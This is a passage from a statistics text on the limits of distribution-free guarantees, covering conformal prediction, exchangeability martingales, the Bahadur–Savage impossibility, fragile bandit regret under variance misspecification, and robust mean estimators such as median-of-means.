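Hennig (2023), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, gives an example in which the difference between exchangeable and independent data ruins a standard calculation. Take n Gaussian observations with mean μ and variance σ², and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

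(1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the standard error of the average is about 0.32, compared with 0.01 under independence. With a million correlated observations, it would still be about 0.32.

An analyst who assumed independence would report a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.019 around the average. Because of the correlation, that interval contains μ only about 5% of the time.

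The data give no warning, because this model is equivalent to

Xᵢ = μ + Z + Eᵢ,

where Z is a single random draw that all the observations share, and the Eᵢ are independent. In the numerical example Z has variance 0.1 and each Eᵢ has variance 0.9. Z could be the difficulty of this year's exam paper, which raises or lowers every student's mark by the same amount. Within the year, the marks look exactly like i.i.d. draws with mean μ + Z and variance 0.9. Hennig proves that when μ and σ² are unknown, no test on a single run can distinguish one value of ρ from another, however long the run is. (If the analyst knew beforehand that σ² was exactly 1, a sample variance near 0.9 would give the correlation away. Usually the only estimate of the variance comes from the same run.)

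Several independent runs would reveal the correlation, since Z would differ from year to year. Hennig makes the same point about meta-analyses that combine a few large studies. Adding patients to each study doesn't help estimate how much the studies differ, which is why the usual advice is not to model that variation when there are few studies. The exam example was easier because it had 100 class sections, so a teacher could see errors cluster by section. If all 10,000 students had sat in one section, the teacher would have had no other section to compare it with.

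### Prediction intervals that need only exchangeability

Hennig's observations are exchangeable, and some guarantees require only exchangeability. *Conformal prediction* turns the output of any model into a set or interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) begins with a simple version called split conformal prediction. Suppose a model predicts exam marks, and the teacher wants intervals that contain the real mark 90% of the time.

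The teacher takes 99 students who were not in the model's training data and records the distance between each student's predicted and actual marks. These 99 distances are the calibration scores. The teacher then sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that distance is 8 marks, a new student with a predicted mark of 71 gets the interval from 63 to 79.

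The proof uses only the rank of the new student's score, which nobody knows yet, when it is combined with the 99 others. If all 100 students are exchangeable, that rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The interval contains the real mark whenever the rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%, and ties can only raise this probability. A bad model will make the intervals wide, but they will still contain the real mark with 90% probability.

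This guarantee still holds under the correlation that made the confidence interval fail. Z shifts the calibration marks and the new mark by the same amount, so an interval built from this year's marks is in the right place for another mark from this year. For the observations with ρ = 0.1, the interval extends about 1.56 on each side of the run's average. The confidence interval failed because it was meant to cover μ, and a single run contains little information about how far μ + Z is from μ.

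However, the new student must belong to the same run. If the teacher calibrates on this year's marks and predicts next year's, the new exam paper has a new Z, and the 100 scores are no longer exchangeable. Average coverage falls from 90% to about 86% if ρ = 0.1, and to about 66% if ρ = 0.5. The teacher can't tell from this year's marks which of these to expect.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration students. If the teacher uses one set of 99 scores for thousands of students, the share of marks inside the intervals will vary between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Very high coverage also needs more than 99 scores. For 99.5%, the interval would need the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so it has to be infinite. Vovk shows that the full i.i.d. assumption allows much smaller error rates in special cases like the seven cards. But he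 argues that little is really lost by assuming only exchangeability, because on data that look typical of i.i.d. draws, methods that use the stronger assumption give much the same prediction sets.

### Betting against exchangeability

Drift, unlike a shared effect, can be detected from the order of the data. An online test checks for it after every new example and can raise an alarm at any time. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) reviews the main method, the *conformal test martingale*. It is easiest to understand as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the data are not exchangeable.

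1. *Score the new example.* A strangeness score measures how unusual the example is, for instance how far off a model's prediction was.
2. *Compute its conformal p-value.* This is the share of all examples so far, including the new one, that are stranger than the new one. A random number θ between 0 and 1 settles ties:

   pₙ = ( number of i with αᵢ > αₙ + θ · number of i with αᵢ = αₙ ) / n,

   where αᵢ is the strangeness score of example i. A small p-value means that the new example is stranger than most.
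3. *Bet.* Before seeing pₙ, the gambler chooses a *betting function* f, which is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The capital is then multiplied by f(pₙ).
4. *Compare the capital with the alarm level*, for instance 20.

If the examples are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank among those so far, whatever order the earlier ones came in. The p-values are therefore independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each bet is fair because f averages 1.

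One possible betting function is f(p) = 0.5p^(−0.5), which increases the capital when p is below 0.25 and at worst halves it. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so two in a row at the start raise it from 1 to 25, past the alarm level of 20.

By Ville's inequality, from 1939, if the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. An alarm level of 20 therefore gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. This is because a gambler who makes only fair bets and stops on reaching 20 has an expected capital of at most 1, and that expectation would exceed 1 if the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%. The hospitals' audit had a fixed sample size, and its specification had to forbid repeats, whereas this test allows a look after every patient.

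The actual false-alarm rate is often below the 5% limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates lower alarm levels for a conformal test that will stop after 200 observations. These levels make the test more sensitive, but the false-alarm rate rises above its target if the test continues past that point.

An alarm that the data are not exchangeable is also evidence against the i.i.d. assumption, since i.i.d. data are exchangeable. The USPS collection of handwritten digits, a standard benchmark, appears to violate exchangeability badly. Vovk scored each image by comparing its distance to the nearest image with the same label and its distance to the nearest image with a different label. A conventional test on the order of these scores gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

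The scoring rule also has to be fixed in advance or treat all the examples so far alike. A model that keeps learning from the stream and scores each example as it arrives may meet neither condition, and then its scores can fail to be exchangeable even when the data are. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this for models that adapt during use and supply the scores for their own monitoring.

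### Why the gambler must not see all the data

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that a gambler who uses the full history of the data can't win by fair bets at all, so reducing each example to a rank is less wasteful than it may seem.

Coin flips show why. The gambler's bets must be fair, or worse than fair, for every exchangeable sequence, including i.i.d. flips of a coin with any bias. One such coin lands heads 99.9999% of the time, so a bet on the next flip must not make a profit on heads. Another almost always lands tails, so the bet must not make a profit on tails either. This holds whatever the earlier flips were, even if equal numbers of heads and tails make such biased coins very implausible. The gambler's capital can therefore never go up, even if the flips alternate perfectly between heads and tails.

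One solution is to discard information by showing the gambler only the p-values. These are uniform under every exchangeable distribution, so the bets have to be fair under only the uniform distribution. Vovk adds that random tie-breaking is essential for coin flips. Without it, the gambler could generally work out each flip from whether the capital had gone up or down, and so recover the discarded information.

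The other way is to keep the full data and drop the requirement that every bet be fair. An *e-process* is a nonnegative running quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop, under every exchangeable distribution. The same alarm rule therefore still works, with the same 5% limit at level 20.

Ramdas and colleagues build a simple e-process for a sequence of coin flips that might strictly alternate, starting with tails. They divide the probability of the observed flips under strict alternation, which is 1 as long as the pattern holds, by their probability under the i.i.d. coin that fits them best. After four alternating flips, the best-fitting coin is fair and gives the flips probability 1/16, so the ratio is 16. After five, the ratio is about 29, which triggers the alarm. If the flips come from an i.i.d. coin, dividing by their probability under that coin would give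 a fair bet. The best-fitting coin gives the flips at least as high a probability, so the e-process is never larger than this fair bet.

The general e-process of Ramdas and colleagues replaces strict alternation with an average over all processes in which each flip depends on the previous one. It grows exponentially if such dependence exists, but it does not detect some obvious patterns. In the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, 0 and 1 are each followed equally often by a 0 and a 1, so the e-process shrinks toward zero. Ramdas and colleagues show how to include dependence on longer histories, but the test's designer still has to decide which patterns to look for.

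### Red wine, white wine and the speed of detection

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration with a trained model. The data were chemical measurements and quality ratings for 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, ran them on either more white wines or all the red ones, and used the martingales to decide when to retrain.

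They split the training wines into three parts and used each in turn for calibration while training on the other two, which produced three martingales. Raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the total probability of a false alarm at or below 3%. With a random forest as the model, all three martingales fell while the wines stayed white. Soon after the red wines arrived, the martingales began to climb, and they reached values around 10⁷⁰.

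The choice of strangeness score made a large difference to the speed. In 1,000 repetitions with smaller samples, the random forest's signed error (actual quality minus predicted quality) led to an alarm after a median of 70 red wines. The size of the error without its sign took 222. The distance from each wine's measurements to the nearest training wine took only 29. That last score ignores the quality ratings completely, so it would also react to a change in the wines that did the predictions no harm. (Weighted versions of these martingales, designed for deployed models, try to avoid such alarms.)

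Vovk and colleagues used a betting strategy called the Simple Jumper, which bets that p-values will be mostly small or mostly large and occasionally moves capital between these bets. It misses changes that leave the average p-value at one half, such as when new examples are either very ordinary or very strange. *Betting on Moments* (Szabadváry, 2026) adds bets on the spread and asymmetry of the p-values. The betting functions have the form 1 + ε·P(p), where P is a *shifted Legendre polynomial*, which averages zero between 0 and 1. The Simple Jumper uses the first of these polynomials, 2p − 1. The second, 6p² − 6p + 1, is positive near 0 and 1 and negative in the middle, so a bet based on it can profit from a change in spread.

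Szabadváry tested the strategies on the same wines in four different orders, using 1,599 wines to start and 4,898 for the test. The table gives the final capital.

| Order of the wines | Simple Jumper | First three polynomials combined |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 10^−8.4 | 10^−19.1 |
| Red, then white | 10^39.4 | 10^49.3 |
| White, then red | 10^32.4 | 10^38.3 |
| Original file order | 10^56.2 | 10^88.9 |

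The original file also lists the red wines first. The capital grew much more on the original order than on one with the wines shuffled within each color, so the order within each color must contain patterns too.

The practical gain is smaller than these huge numbers suggest. In a separate experiment, which followed the retraining setup with a random forest, Szabadváry measured how many red wines passed before an alarm. At an alarm level of 100, the median was 86 for the Simple Jumper and 83 for a combination of the first two polynomials. The medians were 125 and 112 at a level of 10,000, and 165 and 141 at a million. The 2021 paper split the data differently, so its delays are not comparable. The alarm was worth having, because the median error of the quality predictions was 0.486 points for white wines and 0.814 for red. But the switch from white to red wine is a large, abrupt change, so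 the experiment is weak evidence of how the tests would cope with a slow or slight one.

The shuffled row points to a more serious weakness, which is that a fair bet usually loses a little and the losses compound. With the betting function 0.5p^(−0.5), exchangeable data typically shrink the capital by about 18% per example. After 10,000 examples the capital is around 10^−839, and if the data changed at that point, it would take about 1,200 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to bring it up to 20. Szabadváry addresses this by averaging strategies that move their capital at different rates, including one that in effect never bets. That strategy keeps its share of the capital, so the total can't fall below one fifth of its starting value.

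Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard martingales can take time proportional to the length of the stable period to detect a change. They instead divide the initial capital among infinitely many gamblers, the k-th of whom starts betting at example k. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing during the stable period. If the shares are proportional to 1/k^1.1, the gambler who starts at example 10,000 must multiply a tiny stake by about 5 million to detect the change, which takes ten p-values of 0.01 instead of 1,200.

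For a change after T examples, the delay of their full method is about log T / KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence against the old distribution that each new example provides. If Gaussian data shift by 1.2 standard deviations after 10,000 examples, the delay is about 13 examples. They also prove that, for late changes, no method with the same control of false alarms has a shorter delay to leading order.

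### How much coverage a violation costs

An alarm shows that the data are not exchangeable, but not how badly a guarantee has suffered. For conformal prediction, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the damage. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new example and the i-th one swapped. R(Z) is the list of scores that Z produces. If the target coverage is 1 − α, then

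coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) · Σ d_TV( R(Z), R(Zⁱ) ),

where d_TV is total variation distance and the sum runs over the n calibration examples. Exchangeable data make every distance zero. If the examples are independent but come from different distributions, each term is at most twice the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new example.

Suppose 50 of the 99 calibration students come from the new student's population, and the other 49 come from a population at distance 0.1. The bound of Barber and colleagues guarantees coverage of at least 90% − 2 × 49 × 0.1/100, or about 80%. When all the calibration students come from one population and the new student comes from another, the definition of total variation distance gives a stronger guarantee. At distance 0.05, it guarantees coverage of at least 85%, while the bound of Barber and colleagues guarantees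 only about 80%.

Their bound is most useful when the data are clearly not exchangeable but each example still resembles the new one. In their example, the probability that a label is 1 alternates between 0.49 and 0.51. With enough data, a test can detect the alternation almost with certainty, and every exchangeable distribution is far from the true one. Yet coverage is at least 86%, because any one label has nearly the same distribution as any other, so an alarm from the test would be correct but would hardly matter.

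The bound also suggests reducing the loss of coverage by giving recent calibration scores more weight. If a score's weight falls by 1% with each step into the past, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per step, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. With the same weights, an abrupt change 300 steps ago lowers coverage by at most 5 percentage points, however large the change was. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, and the user has to fix the weights without looking at the data.

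Barber and colleagues tried this on 3,444 records from the Australian electricity market, predicting how much power one state transferred to another. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of the true values. On a shuffled copy of the records they covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the order of the data. Weights that fell by 1% with each step back in time raised coverage on the original records to 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers also gave recent records more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones.

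Election night is a harder case because the counties that report first are not a random sample. To imitate early reporting, Barber and colleagues calibrated on 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 others. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the actual change in only 74.3% of those other counties.

Nobody can calculate the bound from the data, because it depends on distances between distributions and the data contain only one draw from each. Barber and colleagues call it an open question whether any method can determine from a given dataset if coverage is likely to hold. To use the bound, the teacher has to argue that the distances are small, based on how exams and enrollment work.

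### Departures that no test can detect

Ramdas and colleagues point out that no test can have power against every departure from exchangeability. If the first coin in a sequence has a different bias from all the others, the flips are not exchangeable, but the only evidence is a single flip. The same problem affects any change that comes very early in a stream. Examples from before the change soon become a negligible share of the total, so later examples are compared almost entirely with others from the new distribution. In one of the wine experiments, a martingale stopped growing partway through the red wines for this reason. An early change that isn't detected soon after it happens may therefore never trigger an alarm.

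Some dependent processes can also produce data that look independent. Suppose a sensor sticks at 1 as soon as it first reads 1, and its first reading is 1. It then records only 1s, just as a working sensor would where the true value is always 1.

No test on a single run can detect a shared effect like the difficulty of the exam paper, although the results of students who sat two different papers could reveal it. Similarly, a martingale computed on the hospitals' scans up to the end of February provides no information about a scanner they install in March.

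The original order can also be lost when someone shuffles a file before sharing it. Shuffling makes the rows exchangeable, so they will almost certainly pass every test in this section, even if the original data drifted for years. To recover the order, a teacher who receives such a file has to ask whoever made it when each student took the course.

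## Bounded values and thin tails

Even when examples are independent, their average can be misleading if a rare value is large enough to change it. The margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 test cases relied on zero-one loss never exceeding 1. The cost of a mistake, the size of an insurance claim and the length of a repair have no such natural limit, so guarantees about their averages need an assumption about the *tails* of the distribution, meaning the probability of extreme values.

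### Two assumptions about extreme values

A variable has *bounded support* if it always lies between two fixed numbers. A weaker assumption allows values of any size but makes large ones very improbable. A variable Z is *sub-Gaussian* with variance proxy σ² if

E[ exp(θ(Z − E[Z])) ] ≤ exp(σ²θ²/2) for every number θ.

The probability that Z is at least t above its mean is then at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)), and the same bound applies below the mean. A Gaussian with variance σ² satisfies the definition with equality.

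The proof of Hoeffding's inequality used boundedness only to show that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), which is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ² = 1/4. The same proof therefore works for unbounded values that satisfy this condition.

A single value above b refutes the assumption that all values are at most b. A specification of sub-Gaussian tails must state σ², because any finite set of observations is compatible with a large enough σ². Once σ is fixed, two observations more than 20σ apart would be almost conclusive evidence against the assumption. At least one of them would be more than 10σ from the mean, which has probability at most 2·exp(−50), or about 4 × 10⁻²², for any one observation. However, a sample without extreme values is only weak evidence that none exist.

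### A mean that 10,000 observations can miss

Suppose the four hospitals want to know the average compensation they will pay per scan for their rule's mistakes. One scan in 100,000 leads to a payment of $1,000,000, and the rest lead to none, so the mean is $10.

A random sample of 10,000 scans contains no payment with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. The average and the sample variance are then both zero, so the usual confidence interval is the single point $0. If the sample contains one payment, the average is $100, ten times the true mean. No sample of this size can give an average between $0 and $100. The standard deviation is about $3,160, so the hospitals would need about 10 million scans to get a standard error of $1.

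With 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of the probability lies above the largest of the 10,000 observations, whatever the distribution. If the variable exceeds some value with probability 0.03%, the chance that all 10,000 observations are at or below that value is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%.

But this result does not limit the size of the values in that last 0.03%. If they are all $1 million, they contribute $300 to the mean, and if they are all $1 billion, they contribute $300,000.

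### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

A better calculation cannot avoid this problem, because useful confidence intervals for a mean do not exist without some restriction on the distribution. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for values with no upper or lower bound. If a procedure's interval contains the mean with probability at least 95% for every distribution with a finite mean, then whatever the true distribution is, the interval contains any given real number with probability at least 95%. Its expected length is therefore infinite.

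The proof contaminates a distribution with a rare, huge value. Take any distribution P with mean μ, and any number y above μ. With a small probability ε, replace the draw from P with a fixed value v, chosen so that the new mean is exactly y. This requires

ε = (y − μ)/(v − μ),

so ε can be as small as we like if v is large enough. A sample of n draws from the contaminated distribution includes a replacement with probability at most nε, and otherwise it looks exactly like a sample from P. Under the contaminated distribution, the interval must contain y at least 95% of the time, because y is the mean. Under P, it must therefore contain y at least 95% − nε of the time.

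For example, let P be the standard Gaussian, with n = 10,000, y = 1,000 and v = 10¹². Then ε is 10⁻⁹, and the interval must contain 1,000 with probability at least 94.999%, although the true mean is 0. A larger v brings this bound as close to 95% as we like. The same argument works for a y below the mean if v is a huge negative number.

Tests have the same limitation. Bertanha and Moreira (2016) explain in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* that any test of whether a mean is zero has power no greater than its false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly rejects a mean of zero at most 5% of the time also rejects a mean of one million at most 5% of the time. They also report that any procedure that always produces finite intervals has a confidence level of zero, because for some distributions the intervals miss the mean almost every time.

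Contamination also prevents data from confirming a tail assumption. A huge value with a tiny probability can raise the variance from 1 to a billion while leaving almost every sample unchanged. So if a test usually reports a variance below 2 on Gaussian data, it will usually report the same for some distribution with a variance of a billion. The scattered points that tests for a Gaussian fail to detect are harmless to some learners, but a huge value changes the mean that the user wants to estimate. A limit on the tails has to come from knowledge of how the values arise, or from a rule that caps them.

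### Bandit algorithms and their margins

Some algorithms have a tail assumption built in as a number, and bandit algorithms show what can happen when that number is wrong. In a *bandit problem*, an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes only the chosen arm's reward. A teacher faces this problem when assigning each new student to one of two revision courses and recording how much the student's mark improves. The *regret* after T rounds is the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If one course improves marks by 2 less on average than the other and 300 students have taken it, the regret is 600 marks.

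An *upper-confidence-bound* rule gives each arm a score, equal to its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and chooses the arm with the highest score. For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², one such rule, called KL-UCB, uses the margin

σ · √( 2·log(1 + t·log² t) / N ),

where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the algorithm has chosen that arm. An arm with few trials has a wide margin, so the algorithm tries it again before giving up on it.

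*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces the usual proofs to the single condition that, with high probability, every arm's average stays within its margin of the true mean. If an arm is worse than the best one by Δ, its margin is at most Δ/4 after on the order of log T/Δ² trials. The algorithm could then choose it again only if some arm's average were outside its margin, which the condition rules out. The expected regret from this arm is therefore at most of order log T/Δ. The proof uses the assumption of bounded or sub-Gaussian rewards only to establish the condition.

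### What happens when the assumed variance is too small

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms that achieve the lowest possible expected regret, to leading order, for a given family of reward distributions. They found a weakness even when the rewards do belong to that family. For Gaussian rewards, and many other continuous ones, the regret R(T) satisfies

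Pr( R(T) > x ) ≈ 1/x

for x between any fixed power of T and a fixed fraction of T. (The symbol ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides' logarithms tends to 1.) The expected regret grows only as log T, but the expected square of the regret grows roughly as fast as T or faster.

Large regret typically starts when the best arm's first rewards are unusually low. The algorithm then rarely chooses that arm again, so its low estimate is slow to correct. This takes only about log T low rewards, and the probability of such a run falls as a power of T. Overrating a bad arm for most of the T rounds would take on the order of T unusually high rewards, which is exponentially less likely.

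This kind of bad luck is more common when the true variance is higher than the assumed one. Suppose the algorithm assumes a variance of σ² but the Gaussian rewards of both arms have variance σ₀². Fan and Glynn prove that the exponent in the tail of the regret changes from −1 to −σ²/σ₀². If σ₀² is larger than σ², the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²). The table gives examples.

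| True variance ÷ assumed variance | Probability of regret above x | Growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about x^−1 | log T |
| 1.1 | about x^−0.91 | at least about T^0.09 |
| 1.5 | about x^−0.67 | at least about T^0.33 |
| 2 | about x^−0.5 | at least about T^0.5 |
| 4 | about x^−0.25 | at least about T^0.75 |

Fan and Glynn emphasize that even the slightest underestimate of the variance rules out logarithmic regret in the limit, but a small underestimate may not matter in practice. Ignoring constants, a 10% underestimate gives a term of T^0.09, which is smaller than log T until T reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷, so the error could go unnoticed indefinitely. A fourfold underestimate gives T^0.75, which is 1,000 after only 10,000 rounds, when log T is about 9.

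Their simulations agree with the predicted exponents. The simulations used two Gaussian arms with means 0.1 and 0 and an algorithm that assumed a variance of 1, while the true variance ranged from 1 to 4. They measured how often the worse arm received at least 80% of the trials. With the correct variance, the theory predicts that this probability falls tenfold when T grows tenfold. With a true variance of 4, T must grow 10,000-fold for the same fall.

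Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect, even if the algorithm uses the right variance. If each Gaussian reward has correlation β with the previous one from the same arm, the tail exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β). At β = 0.5, expected regret therefore grows at least about as fast as T^0.67.

Bounded rewards do not solve this problem. Fan and Glynn calculate exponents for two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, where the best arm returns 1 in 80% of trials and the other in 70%. If the rewards are independent, the exponent is −1.34, safely below −1. If the best arm instead returns 1 with probability 0.5 after a 0 and 0.875 after a 1, it still returns 1 in 80% of trials over the long run, but the exponent rises to −0.58.

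### More exploration as a safeguard

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more than the assumed variance requires. For Gaussian rewards, this means replacing σ² in the margin with (1 + b)σ², where the user chooses b > 0. The margin widens by a factor of √(1 + b), and the tail exponent becomes −(1 + b) if the original variance was right. Expected regret remains logarithmic for all sub-Gaussian rewards with a variance proxy up to (1 + b)σ². In simulations with 7,000 rounds, the exponents were close to the predicted −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75 for b = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

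In exchange, the algorithm tries each worse arm 1 + b times as often, to leading order. With b = 1, the teacher is protected if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one, but the expected regret doubles if the assumed variance was right. Fan and Glynn also prove that any algorithm with tails this light across the whole family of reward distributions must try each worse arm at least that often.

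More exploration also helped when rewards were dependent. For Gaussian rewards with a correlation of 0.45, Fan and Glynn multiplied exploration by 2.9 and obtained an exponent slightly below −1.1 over 10,000 rounds. They don't prove this case, but they prove a similar result for rewards that follow certain Markov chains with finitely many values. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, a 2026 follow-up, extends upper limits on the regret tail to rewards with bounded support or bounded moments.

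The teacher still has to choose b, which requires an upper limit on the true variance. Past rewards can show that a proposed limit is too low, but they cannot show that it is high enough, because of the contamination argument.

### Making the assumption true or weakening it

A user can avoid testing a tail assumption by making it true or by choosing a method that needs a weaker one. The table compares four options for independent observations.

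| Method | What it estimates | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with a built-in limit | The mean loss | A limit small enough to be useful |
| Clipping at c | The mean of the clipped values | A tail assumption to say anything about the original mean |
| Truncated mean | The original mean | A known limit on the variance or another moment |
| Median-of-means | The original mean | A finite variance or similar moment, and a known limit on it to state a margin |

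A built-in limit can come from a definition, as with zero-one loss, or from a contract. If the hospitals buy insurance that pays everything above $5,000 per claim, no scan can cost them more than $5,000, apart from the premium. For 10,000 scans, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about $68 on their average cost. If they had only a legal cap of $1,000,000 per claim, the margin would be about $13,600.

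A cap can help more when the sample contains no payments. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of scans lead to a payment, so under the legal cap the mean is at most $300. This bound is 30 times the true mean, but without a cap there would be no upper bound on the mean.

*Clipping* replaces every value above a cutoff c with c. If the hospitals clip payments at $5,000 without buying insurance, they get the same $68 margin, but it applies to the mean of the clipped payments. That mean is 5 cents, while the mean of the actual payments is $10. If the hospitals had insurance, the clipped amounts would be what they actually pay. Since they don't, they need a tail assumption to relate the two means. For example, if the mean of X² is at most u, clipping a nonnegative X at c lowers its mean by at most u/c.

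A *truncated mean* replaces values beyond a cutoff with zero and raises the cutoff as the sample grows, so that the bias disappears. With n observations, a permitted failure probability δ, and an upper bound u on the mean of X², a suitable cutoff is √(u·n/log(1/δ)). The bias and the random error are then both of order √(u·log(1/δ)/n), the same dependence on n and δ as for Gaussian data. The user must know u in advance to set the cutoff.

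*Median-of-means*, which needs no cutoff, splits the n data points at random into k equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. A few extreme values can distort only a few of the averages. If the standard deviation is σ, Chebyshev's inequality implies that each group's average is within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half the averages are, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to exp(−k/8).

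Median-of-means is most useful when the permitted failure probability is tiny. For 10,000 observations and a failure probability of 5%, it uses 24 groups and gives a margin of about 0.10σ, while applying Chebyshev's inequality to the ordinary average gives a smaller margin of 0.045σ. For a failure probability of one in a million, the margins are about 0.21σ for median-of-means and 10σ for the ordinary average. Bandit algorithms require such small probabilities because their margins must hold in every round.

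Calculating the median doesn't require σ, but calculating the margin does. For the compensation payments, almost all the group averages are zero, so the estimate is $0. If the hospitals know that σ is about $3,160, the 95% margin is about $310, and the interval correctly includes $10. If they instead estimate σ from a sample without payments, the margin is zero.

### The price of not knowing the limit

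Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, calculate how much worse a bandit algorithm can do without this number. If the algorithm is given a limit on the mean of the squared reward, its worst-case regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as √T. If a limit exists but the algorithm isn't given it, the best possible rate is T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the regret after a million rounds is then 10,000 instead of 1,000. Their algorithm achieves the T^(2/3) rate by exploring on a fixed schedule, comparing the arms by median-of-means, and then committing to one.

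An algorithm can do better if the user replaces the missing number with an assumption about the shape of the tail. In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) propose a condition called visibility. Consider an event of small probability *p*, such as a very large reward, which typically has not happened after about 1/*p* trials. Visibility requires that the part of the mean that comes from this event be at most *a* times the standard error of the average observed reward at that point. This must hold for every event with probability at most *q*. Many heavy-tailed distributions satisfy the condition because their moderately large values are evidence that very large ones can occur.

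Given the constants a and q, Do and Nguyen's algorithm has logarithmic regret if the best arm is visible and every arm has a finite mean, even if the variances are infinite. They also prove that without these constants, no algorithm has logarithmic regret for all visible best arms.

If the $1,000,000 payments were an arm's rewards, that arm would violate visibility for any q of at least 1 in 100,000. A sample of all zeros would have a standard error of zero but miss $10 of the mean. The arm would satisfy visibility with a smaller q, but the guarantee would then allow more than 5 million × log T trials of each worse arm.

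### A lower limit on the mean of nonnegative values

The contamination proof needs huge negative values to pull a mean down. If values can't be negative, a rare event can hide a much higher mean but not a much lower one. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, use this to test whether the mean of nonnegative observations is at most a given number m, with no assumption about the upper tail. Write xᵢ for observation i divided by m. One of their p-values is

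p = the minimum, over t between 0 and 1, of Π 1/(1 − t + t·xᵢ).

For a fixed t, the product of the factors 1 − t + t·xᵢ is the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets a share t of it on each observation. If the mean is at most m, these bets are fair or unfavorable. Choosing the most profitable t after seeing the data would normally invalidate the guarantee. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that this p-value is nevertheless valid for every sample size, and Zhu and Duchi proved it, as did another group independently. The proof doesn't require independent observations, only that the expected value of each one, given all the others, is at most m.

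Suppose ten randomly chosen scanner repairs each cost $1,500, and a hospital asks whether the mean cost could be $1,000 or less. The minimum is at t = 1, so the p-value is 1/1.5¹⁰, or about 1.7%. With a mean of $1,000, this sample is most likely if repairs cost $1,500 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. Its probability is then (2/3)¹⁰, which equals the p-value.

Testing every possible m in this way gives a lower confidence limit for the mean. Zhu and Duchi also construct a second p-value, which extends the standard exact test for proportions, and prove that the smaller of the two p-values is still valid. For means only slightly above m, this combined test has the best possible power in large samples.

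Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the 1956 argument to show that the mean of nonnegative values has no useful upper confidence limit without a further restriction. Zhu and Duchi mention that their tests could certify that mean revenue is above a threshold or that mean spending is within a budget. A lower limit can certify the revenue claim, but for spending it can only show that the mean is over budget. The hospitals want to know that compensation will not cost too much, so they still need the legal cap or the insurance policy.

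## Comparing training inputs with deployment inputs before the model is used

A legal cap makes the hospitals' cost estimate for 2026 reliable, but they will use their rule on patients in 2027. Their January audit compares the two years, but they can't complete it until the panel has labeled 2,500 new scans. Unlabeled scans are available sooner, and the hospitals can use them to check whether the inputs have changed and sometimes whether the change matters.

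### What a shift can cost

Let P be the training distribution of inputs and labels together, and let Q be the deployment distribution. For any loss between 0 and 1,

E_Q[loss] ≤ E_P[loss] + d_TV(P, Q),

where d_TV is total variation distance. For zero-one loss this is immediate, because a mistake is an event. For other losses, the expected loss equals the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. "The loss exceeds t" is an event too, so none of these probabilities can rise by more than the distance, and neither can their average.

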